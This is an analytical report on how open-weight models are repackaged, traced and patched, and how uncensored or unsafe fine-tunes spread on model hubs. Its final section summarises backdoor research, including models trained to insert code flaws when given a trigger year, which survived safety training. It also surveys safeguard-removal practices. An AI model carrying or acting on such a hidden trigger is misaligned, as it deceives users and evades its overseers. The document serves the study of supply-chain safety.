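Repackagers also make nearly all the GGUF files that people run on personal computers. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54, or about one in 530.

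Counting repositories understates Alibaba's role, because its own conversions can be popular. Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 5 March 2025. By 11 March the Hub showed these downloads for the original and four GGUF versions:

| Uploader | Version | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | original | 169,234 |
| bartowski, an independent repackager | GGUF | 126,981 |
| lmstudio-community | GGUF | 88,389 |
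| Alibaba | GGUF | 81,572 |
| Unsloth | GGUF | 53,800 |

Alibaba had 23% of the downloads of these GGUF versions, far more than one in 530. But most people who chose one of the four got it from another uploader, even though an official version was available within days.

The share of downloads that goes to repackaged models varies widely by developer. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), from an automated news site, uses base-model tags to credit downloads of language models to the original developer. In September 2026, versions from other accounts, including fine-tunes and quantized copies, received 38% of the downloads credited to Qwen, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure may be low partly because it released GPT-OSS at about 4 bits per parameter, so others had less need to shrink it. This suggests that developers can keep more of their users by publishing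 the formats those users need.

### Three steps from the developer

Here is how a model from Alibaba can reach someone's laptop through two other organisations:

1. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B and released the weights in September 2024.
2. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained that model further on answers from its own, much larger model R1. It released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.
3. Unsloth converted DeepSeek's model to GGUF in several sizes.
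4. A user downloads one of Unsloth's 4-bit files and runs it in LM Studio.

A user who gets the file from Unsloth is two steps from DeepSeek and three from Alibaba. The file combines what the model learned from Alibaba's original data with DeepSeek's changes to its behaviour and Unsloth's rounding errors. If the model gives a harmful answer, the user cannot easily tell which of the three companies introduced the problem.

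The links were also incomplete. In March 2025 the Hub listed no base model for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 1.53 million downloads over the previous month. Anyone who searched the tags for descendants of Qwen2.5-32B would have missed it, and probably Unsloth's copy too.

### The hidden part of the network

Missing tags are common. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on the Hub specify a parent. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so the share of derivatives with a missing tag must be lower than the share of all models without one, but it can't be calculated from the tags alone.

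The gap extends to the most downloaded model on the Hub, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Its page lists its base model as a six-layer network uploaded by the account nreimers. That network was made by keeping every second layer of a twelve-layer Microsoft model. The Stochastic Parrot nevertheless credits nreimers with 258 million downloads in September 2026, more than Google's 199 million, which suggests that the tags don't trace the network back to Microsoft. If Microsoft found a fault in its twelve-layer model, it could not use the tags to find all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

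Other tags are wrong. In March 2025 the Hub listed CogView4-6B, an image generator, as a fine-tune of the language model GLM-4-9B. CogView4 uses GLM-4 to interpret the user's prompt, but a separate network generates the image. A fault in GLM-4 could still affect CogView4, though not in the way it would affect a fine-tune.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a method for filling in missing labels, such as whether a derivative is a fine-tune or a quantized copy, from the rest of the model's metadata. Accuracy varies by label and reaches up to 98.9%. The method helps when the parent is known but how the model was derived from it is not, though it cannot identify a parent that nobody recorded.

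Even correct tags omit some shared origins. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in several sizes, and Laufer and colleagues treat each size as the start of a separate tree because no derivative link connects the sizes. If they share training data, the same flaw could appear in several trees.

A merged model has more than one parent, and it can inherit a flaw from any of them. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 documented models and found that merging was roughly 35 times as common among language models as among image models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants. When Laufer and colleagues measured the depth of model family trees, they kept only the first-listed parent of each merge, which made the calculation manageable but left out other parents a flaw could have come from. They expect that nearly all models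 could end up in one connected network if merging becomes more common.

Private derivatives are missing from the public data. Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models than the public sites do. If a bank fine-tunes Qwen for its own staff, the Hub records at most a few downloads, and Alibaba may never learn that the derivative exists.

### Reading ancestry from the weights

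When a model's parent isn't recorded, its weights can show which model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter so little that parent and child remain nearly identical, whereas models trained separately have unrelated parameters even if they share an architecture. Horwitz and colleagues propose using these similarities to fill gaps in the map of models, along with methods that infer what a model does and how well it performs.

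*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turned the idea into a tool. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100–300 MB of the 15 GB file in about two minutes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape and compares the values with those from 37 known base models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. If every model took two minutes, 100 computers could sample three million models in about six weeks.

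They tested the tool on 15 models whose developers had documented their ancestry, comparing each with eight possible base models. The tool identified the parent of all 13 models that had one among the eight, and it made no false match in the other 107 comparisons. But the test is small. Its results are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, and even a 1% false-match rate would mean tens of thousands of false matches across the Hub.

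The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge. The parents of a merge usually come from the same base model, so their parameters are almost identical and a direct comparison says little. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base model first. If b, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and y are the sampled parameters of the base, the two parents and the merge, then

y − b ≈ α<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub> − b) + α<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub> − b),

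and the tool finds the proportions α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> that fit best. Suppose two parameters are 1.00 and 0.50 in the base, 1.02 and 0.50 in the first parent, and 1.00 and 0.54 in the second. If they are 1.012 and 0.516 in the merge, its differences from the base are 0.012 and 0.016. The first is 60% of the first parent's change and the second is 40% of the second parent's, so the proportions are 0.6 and 0.4. For a real merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The method needs samples from the right parents, so it cannot identify one that its users never thought to include.

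Comparing weights doesn't always reveal whether one model descends from another. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's behaviors and flaws without sharing any parameters, and people can alter weights to hide their origin. Evidence of descent can also be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistical profiles of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen.

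Another approach does not require the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which models came from which by comparing the probabilities they give to the same texts. This works because a fine-tune gives unusually high probabilities to its training texts, and models derived from it inherit this tendency. On a benchmark of 25 family trees, one of the paper's two methods recovered the links better than any other method tested. The approach could help with models that a company offers only through an online service, provided the service reveals the probabilities.

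Tracing whether a safety fix reached a fine-tune requires identifying the version of the base model, not just its family. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool sometimes matches a fine-tune equally well to versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B because the two are so similar. If a safety fix changed the weights only slightly, the tool might likewise fail to distinguish derivatives of the original model from derivatives of the fixed one.

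## How does a safety fix reach copies already made?

Tags and weight comparisons can show which models need a fix, but somebody still has to deliver it. If Alibaba learned that Qwen3.8-27B gives dangerous answers in one language and found a fix, it would have five main ways to get it to existing users. Some of those users will have pinned a version, meaning they told their software to fetch one exact set of files and ignore later changes.

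| Route | Who gets the fix automatically | Pinned versions | Quantized copies | Fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the files in the same repository | Users whose software loads the latest files by name | Keep the fault | Repackager must convert the model again | Maker must retrain or add the change |
| Release a new version in a new repository | Nobody | Keep the fault | Repackager must convert the new version | Maker must retrain or add the change |
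| Correct the prompt template or the code around the model | Users who load the shared template or upgrade the shared software | Keep the old template, but benefit from new software | Keep the old template, but benefit from new software | Keep the old template, but benefit from new software |
| Publish an adapter with the fix | Nobody | User can attach it | User can attach it if the software allows | User can attach it, with uncertain results |
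| Withdraw the model | Nobody, but new downloads stop | Work only where a copy is already saved | Stay online | Stay online |

### What each route requires

Replacing a model's files on the Hub reaches the most people without any effort on their part. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) explains that every repository on the Hub keeps a history of changes, called commits. Developers can mark an important commit with a tag such as v1.0. A program that asks for a model by name gets the newest commit, but one that also names a commit or tag, which is called pinning, keeps getting the old files. Pinning protects users if an attacker takes over the developer's account and uploads a malicious file, but it also keeps out safety fixes. People who saved a GGUF file to a laptop also keep the old version until they download the new one.

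Adapters are a special case because their users load the base model separately. If they load it by name, they get the repaired weights automatically. But the adapter's maker trained it to work with the old weights, so it could weaken the fix or perform worse than before.

Publishing the fix in a new repository is safer for people who need their model's behaviour to stay the same. But everyone who wants the fix has to hear about it and change the model's name in their code.

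The prompt template turns a conversation into the format the model learned in training, and it can include standing instructions, such as to refuse certain requests. A developer can correct the template in minutes without changing the weights. However, a fine-tune's repository usually has its own copy, and so does a GGUF file, so correcting the original doesn't update them. A fix in shared software reaches more widely because it applies to every file users open with that software, including old derivatives that nobody maintains. It can block dangerous code hidden in a file, but it cannot change what the model has learned.

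Users can attach an adapter without replacing the model, but they can also leave it off, so it helps only people who want the fix. Withdrawing a model does not repair copies already made, and at best reduces the number of new users.

### Why a fine-tune keeps the old fault

Suppose a base model has weights W, fine-tuning a copy changes them by D, and a later repair to the base changes them by S. The repaired base is W + S, but the fine-tune is still W + D because it has its own copy of the old weights.

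The maker of the fine-tune can repeat the training from W + S, which requires computing time and the original training data. Or the maker can subtract the old base model from the repaired one to get S, then add S to the fine-tune. If a parameter is 0.50 in the old base, 0.48 in the repaired base and 0.53 in the fine-tune, S is −0.02 and the fine-tune's new value is 0.51. The second method takes minutes, but the maker needs both versions of the base model, and they must have the same layout.

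The sum is easy to calculate, but the resulting model may not behave as intended. Each parameter's effect depends on the others, so a change that makes the base model refuse a request may do little in a model whose other parameters fine-tuning has changed. It could also damage the skill the fine-tune was meant to add.

### Experiments on transferring changes

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this arithmetic between releases of the same model. They took the changes Meta had made to turn Llama 3.0 8B into a model that follows instructions, and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are percentages:

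| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With the 3.0 changes added | Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

Without any training, the combined model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own version. It was still far behind in competition mathematics, but Llama 3.0 Instruct had scored only 28.8 on that test, so it had little skill to transfer.

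Lin and colleagues also tested a case closer to that of an outside developer whose base model gets a new release. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, which raised its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the same changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2%. The method also helped with Malagasy, but the Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%.

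The method can fail badly when two versions are too far apart. Researchers took five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and fine-tuned each one on mathematics. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the changes from fine-tuning the previous snapshot raised its score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the changes from a much earlier snapshot cut its score to 17.3%. Further training, which the method is meant to avoid, raised that model's score to 78.7%.

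*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) takes another approach to versions that have drifted apart. The method first reorders the units inside one model to line up with those in the other, then transfers the changes. The paper also warns that developers must check that such updates do not compromise the model.

A safety fix should be easier to transfer than a whole new release, because it probably changes the weights less. But Lin and colleagues tested skills, and a loss of skill shows up in ordinary benchmarks. If a safety fix fails to transfer, the fine-tune may still perform well at its intended task, and its maker may not notice without testing it on the harmful requests.

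In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) tested a way to restore safeguards that fine-tuning had weakened. They trained a copy of a safe model to be harmful, then subtracted its weights from the original's to get a "safety vector", which they added to the fine-tuned models. The share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models where fine-tuning could change every weight. The models kept most of their skill at their tasks. This is good evidence that adding such a vector can restore safeguards the base model already had, but it doesn't show that a new fix would work equally well.

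### How often do developers update their models?

Someone has to make each of these repairs, but most uploaders do very little after the first upload. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) examined more than 380,000 models in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*. The median model had three commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, which suggests that many "updates" were part of the original upload. Only 2.46% of commits were purely corrective, and this category included typo fixes in the documentation.

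The researchers also divided the models into two groups by activity, and 83.5% fell into the low-maintenance group. High-maintenance models averaged 11,390 downloads, compared with 241 for low-maintenance models. Multiplying these averages by the size of each group gives the high-maintenance models about 90% of all downloads. This is encouraging, since someone might respond to a fault in those repositories. But some developers' software makes a commit at every training step, which looks like maintenance in these data, and a busy repository may never have had a safety fix.

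Users also have trouble telling what an update contains. Castaño and colleagues (2024) found tagged releases in just over 550 of about 380,000 models, or roughly one in 700. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found version numbers in the names of 6.64% of 52,227 language models. Weight files accounted for 40.87% of all file changes in these repositories, and almost none of those changes came with a new version number in the model's name. Many developers put new versions in separate repositories instead.

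Even when developers number a model's versions, a user cannot assume that "v1.1" is a small repair. In ordinary software, a move from 1.0 to 2.0 usually signals changes that could break other programs, while a move from 1.0 to 1.1 should be safe. Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major and minor versions of models.

The people who build software on these models rarely replace them either. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from open-source GitHub projects that use open-weight models, starting from each project's first use of a model. The set of models changed in 14.4% of the pairs, while the set of ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1%. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 1,263 were additions and only 44 replaced one model with another. Among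 changes to libraries, 39% were updates to a different version of the same library.

These projects would therefore be slow to adopt a fix released in a new repository. The study cannot show how they would respond to a fix released in the old repository, because software that loads a model by name would fetch the new files without any change to the project's code.

### The move to safetensors

The safety fix with the longest record of spreading across the Hub is the move from pickle files, which can run hidden code, to safetensors. Hugging Face released the new format in September 2022. Hugging Face and two partners later commissioned an outside security audit, and the results allowed safetensors to become the default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the Hub,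 according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*.

This fix was unusually easy to apply because converting a file doesn't require retraining the model. Hugging Face also built a tool that converted the file and sent the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change the owner can accept with a click. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model.

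Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that the conversion tool had sent requests to 35,094 repositories by August 2024. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Owners who discussed a request often wanted to check the converted file first, and some reported files that would not load or models that performed worse. They also had reason to be careful with the tool itself, because in February 2024 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service.

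Adding a safetensors file to a repository did not remove the old, unsafe file. Casey and colleagues examined older repositories that were still active in 2024 and found that 98.7% of those that had added a safetensors file had also kept the unsafe one. Software that requested the unsafe file would still get it.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files had grown from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. That growth overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors version, and many users will have downloaded that version instead.

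Pickle appears to be much less common in new models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found that only 9.3% used pickle. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension and included models of all ages. But the gap is large, and it fits Casey and colleagues' findings. A new default changed what people uploaded from then on, while most owners of old repositories left their files alone.

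PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, addressed the same danger by changing how files are loaded. In November 2022 it introduced a safe way of loading pickle files that allows only a short list of approved operations, and about two years later it made this the default. Anyone who upgrades is protected when loading old files as well as new ones, without waiting for the uploaders to replace them.

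But the safe loader also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the safe loader could not load. Some libraries, including the language-processing library flair, switch the protection off so that their models keep working, which can leave their users at risk even with the latest PyTorch installed.

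### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Hub in October 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links behind the model's training data, included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended that, where feasible, hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards.

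Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, according to the Associated Press. Runway called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so it did not present the removal as a response to the Stanford report. The next day, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, but this could not change models that people had already trained.

Programs that requested Runway's repository by name stopped working on machines without a saved copy. But the model's licence allowed redistribution, and other accounts soon uploaded the same weights. One described its copy as a mirror of Runway's repository and said it had no connection with the company. Developers could fix their programs by changing the repository name in the code.

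The removal achieved little, since two re-uploads reached the top ten in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of recent models. The licence required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nothing in the files could enforce this. The removal also left Runway, the original publisher, without its best place to post a warning or a repaired version.

Withdrawal might still work for an obscure model if the developer removes it within a day of release, before anyone has saved a copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly two years old, and thousands of people had built tools and fine-tunes around it.

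### How does software patching compare?

Software users are also slow to install fixes, though they have more help. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic, and it let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable before the flaw became public on 7 April 2014. The share fell to about 11% two days later and about 3% after almost two months. When the researchers tested whether warnings helped, 39.5% of the server operators they contacted installed the fix over eight days, compared with 26.8% of those they had not yet contacted.

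Heartbleed got enormous publicity, and each website had to replace only one program. The Log4j flaw of December 2021 is a closer match for models built from other models. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep records of their activity, and many include it only because another library needs it. A week after the disclosure, Google researchers counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, and nearly 5,000 of them had a fixed version. More than 80% of the affected packages were at least two steps away from Log4j, so their maintainers often had to wait for someone else to update first. In 2024, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the software company Sonatype.

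Fixes also spread unevenly on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. Bodin Chinthanet and colleagues (2021) cite studies in which developers sometimes took four to eleven months to respond to a security flaw. They also found that fixes were rarely released alone. Up to 86% of the changes in a release containing a fix were unrelated to it, so users had to accept those changes to get the fix. The problem is worse for new versions of a model, because retraining can alter any of the model's answers.

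Automation helps considerably. Dependabot checks a project's libraries and sends a pull request when one needs a security fix. In a study of 2,904 JavaScript projects, Mahmoud Alfadel and colleagues (2021) found that developers accepted 65% of these requests, often within a day. Model owners accepted 13.9% of the safetensors requests, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the JavaScript projects had signed up for Dependabot, while many model owners had never asked for a conversion.

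### What package managers offer that models lack

A package manager, such as npm, installs libraries and keeps track of which ones a project needs. npm lets developers specify a range of versions. If a developer specifies "^2.1.0", npm will accept any later version below 3.0.0, so a fix numbered 2.1.1 arrives the next time someone installs the project, unless a file locks the old version. People who download a model usually choose between the latest files, whatever they contain, and one exact commit. Version ranges would be of little use for models until developers gave version numbers a consistent meaning.

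Automatic updates depend on tests. When Dependabot proposes a new version of a dependency, the project's tests can show within minutes whether anything has broken. Tests for models are harder to write, because two good answers to the same question can use different words. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found developers adding a second model to their projects just to check the first.

Package managers can also use security advisories, which are public notices that list which versions of a package have a flaw and which version fixes it. A developer can check a whole project against these advisories with one command, npm audit. There seems to be no widely used equivalent for harmful behaviour in models, beyond a warning on the original model's page.

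These features would most help people who load a base model by name, with or without an adapter. Fine-tunes would still be a problem, because a fine-tune is more like a program whose author has copied and edited a library's code, which a package manager cannot update either. But an advisory could prompt the fine-tune's author to repair it if the fine-tune's page recorded the exact commit it started from. The base-model tag names only the repository, so a search for every descendant of a faulty model would also return those built after the fix.

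## How do unsafe fine-tunes arise and spread?

One person can make a copy of a model without safeguards, which is not true of most safety fixes. Repackagers and desktop applications then distribute the copy to users like any other model. Some derivatives are unsafe because somebody removed their safeguards on purpose. Others lost their safeguards by accident when a developer trained the model for an unrelated task, and some inherited weak safeguards or a hidden flaw from their base model. Researchers have mostly counted the deliberate cases, because people who remove safeguards on purpose usually advertise it.

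### Safeguards removed on purpose

People remove a model's refusals by training it further, editing its weights directly, or merging it with a model that rarely refuses. Hobbyists call direct editing "abliteration" and often put the word in the model's name.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the Hub for language models with words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in their names, tags or model cards. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4% of the models on the Hub. These repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

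The labels are mostly accurate. Sokhansanj sent 50 requests, most of them plainly unsafe, to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. The sample favoured larger and newer models from many base families, so the average for all 8,608 modified models could differ. Some of them may still have most of their safeguards, because the search terms included "roleplay".

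Download totals depend heavily on which models count as uncensored. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a classifier on models' descriptions and the links between models. It identified 11,598 uncensored language models on the Hub, averaging 15,461 downloads each. That implies about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's figure. But the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of them, and seven of those ten are original releases from Mistral and EleutherAI with few or no safeguards.

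*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates newly altered models from copies of them. GPT-5 sorted 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, labeling 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies. Nobody checked a sample of these labels by hand, so the totals are approximate. The growth is clearer, with new originals rising from about 89 a month to about 338 after a program called Heretic automated the process in late 2025. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also reports growth, from about 600 abliterated models on the Hub in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

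### Who makes and copies them?

10a Labs found 1,055 accounts that had removed safeguards from models, and 61% of them had published only one uncensored model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three repackagers making 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest, mradermacher, made 2,905 of them and takes requests from users.

Sokhansanj's data also put mradermacher first, with 21.5% of downloads. The top five accounts had 60.6% and the top twenty had 85.8%. (The article's abstract gives the 60% to the top 5% of accounts. That would be 65 accounts, so it must be a slip.)

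Some repackagers seem to convert almost anything. RichardErkhov, the third-largest source of copies, has uploaded more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of those in 10a Labs' data were uncensored. Triangle104, the second-largest, instead picked out models whose names or metadata suggested they were uncensored. Companies use the same network. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of Mistral-Small-24B, and community repackagers made 73 copies of it.

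The originals average 2.4 compressed copies each, but the 192 from one account, huihui-ai, have about 1,800, or more than nine each, while the rest average just under two. Huihui-ai's reputation may attract repackagers, as cumulative advantage would predict, but the account may also choose the base models that people most want to run. A fair test would compare several accounts' uncensored versions of the same base model, released in the same week.

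Openly released image generators rarely refuse requests as chat models do, so their unsafe fine-tunes must be counted differently. The closest equivalent to an unsafe chat fine-tune is an adapter that teaches the generator to depict a particular real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by December 2024. Of these models, 80% were LoRA adapters, and all of them together had 14.9 million downloads. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, while one had shared 975. The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand and judged that 2,083 were for making deepfakes. Of those 2,083, 96% depicted women.

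### Do they simply follow the popular base models?

Llama's share of uncensored models is larger than its share of all derivatives. The two shares would match if every base model were equally likely to lose its safeguards. In 10a Labs' data, 57% of uncensored repositories had a Western base model, and 52% of those used Llama. Another 38% had a Chinese base model, and 80% of those used Qwen. Llama and Qwen therefore each accounted for about 30% of uncensored repositories, even though Hugging Face counts 4.7 times as many Qwen derivatives as Llama derivatives. That is about 11 uncensored repositories for every 100 Llama derivatives, and between two and three for every 100 Qwen derivatives.

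The gap is probably smaller than this. Hugging Face's count relies on base-model tags, which many older Llama derivatives may lack, while 10a Labs also searched models' names.

Changes over time follow popularity more closely. Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, while Qwen was also replacing Llama as the usual base for other derivatives. Since then their share has stayed between 43% and 51%, although Qwen alone reached 69% of all new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data. The two sources count differently because Lambert and Brand leave out simple conversions, but neither suggests that Qwen attracts unusually many unsafe versions. 10a Labs also concludes that people alter Qwen models mainly because they are widely used.

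Among image generators, popularity is a poor guide. The hand-checked sample had two and a half times as many versions of Stable Diffusion as of Flux, yet more of the deepfake models came from Flux:

| Base family | Versions examined | Made for deepfakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7.3% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

Deepfake uploads to Civitai rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux was released. By December, 44.3% of new Flux adapters there depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to Flux's better images and cheaper customisation, which amount to higher fitness for this use. The size of the gap between Flux and Stable Diffusion is uncertain, because they identified base models by searching for their names in version titles, and many Stable Diffusion adapters don't include it there.

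A famous base model can still attract many users to an altered copy. In the autumn listing, the "Heretic-Uncensored" copy of Qwen3.8-27B had nearly a quarter as many downloads as Alibaba's original. Some people may have chosen it because it was already quantized to fit their computers.

### Safeguards lost by accident

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and tested them with 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

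How much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety depends heavily on which examples are used. In 2024 Luxi He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal calculations. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a more natural way for this to happen. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and training them to answer those requests can also make them answer harmful ones. A hospital might do this if its chatbot kept refusing questions about drug doses.

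Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes training adapters for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the last part of the process that turns a harmful request into a refusal. If so, the model may retain much of what it learned about safety, which would explain why developers can often restore lost safeguards.

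Other tests show smaller effects, and sometimes none. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) measured how often models produced toxic text:

| Model | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.3% |
| The researchers' own fine-tune of it | 5.8% |
| A community fine-tune (Guanaco) | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.1% |
| The researchers' own fine-tune of it | 7.3% |
| A community fine-tune for Chinese | 5.5% |
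| A community fine-tune for German (SauerkrautLM) | 4.0% |

Fine-tuning slightly reduced toxicity in the older model. In the newer one, the effect ranged from almost nothing to an increase of more than three percentage points. A Llama 2 model advertised as uncensored scored 10.0%, barely above the 9.3% for Llama 2 before any chat training. But toxicity tests measure offensive language, and a model can explain how to make a weapon without using any, so fine-tuning could have made these models refuse far fewer harmful requests without much effect on their scores.

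No one seems to have tested a large random sample of the Hub's ordinary fine-tunes, so the number that lost safeguards by accident is unknown. It could easily exceed the number of deliberate cases. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent in 2025. If only 2% of them had lost safeguards by accident, that would be about 3,800 models, more than the 3,471 uncensored originals 10a Labs counted. Many of the 191,072 are image or speech models that never refused anything, so the rate among chat models would have to be higher than 2% to reach 3,800.

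### Flaws inherited from the base

A fine-tuned model can give many unsafe answers even if fine-tuning didn't remove any safeguards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of the unsafe requests in Sokhansanj's test, more than twice the rate of any other unmodified model tested. DeepSeek made it from a version of Qwen that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so it may never have had a strong tendency to refuse.

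Lin, Li and colleagues measured what different kinds of derivative keep. They took 12 uncensored models made by each of four methods and sent 55 harmful requests to them and to their base models. This is how often the models answered without refusing:

| How the derivative was made | Base models | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct editing | 12.5% | 68.0% |
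| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Compressed copies of uncensored models answered nearly as large a share of the requests as the models they came from. Merged models' answer rates tended to fall between those of their parents. For example, Konstanta-7B answered 58% of the requests, while its two parents answered 85% and 47%.

Fine-tunes can also inherit a model's mistakes. An adversarial attack on a text classifier changes a few letters or words so that, for example, a spam filter lets a message through. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six kinds of attack on 20 classifiers from the Hub and on 10 chains of models fine-tuned from one another. Of the altered texts that fooled a base model, 71.3% also fooled its fine-tune. Some of them would have fooled unrelated classifiers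 too, so inheritance explains only part of the figure. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on models based on BERT by 12.6% on average, but it made models based on the Electra architecture harder to attack.

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which makes it hard to find by ordinary testing. In 2020 Keita Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT and then fine-tuned it as an unsuspecting user would. In some tests where the model classified reviews as positive or negative, the trigger words still controlled nearly every prediction. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic later trained larger models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers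 planted these backdoors themselves, the experiments show that a backdoor could pass from a model to its fine-tunes, but not that any popular model family has one.

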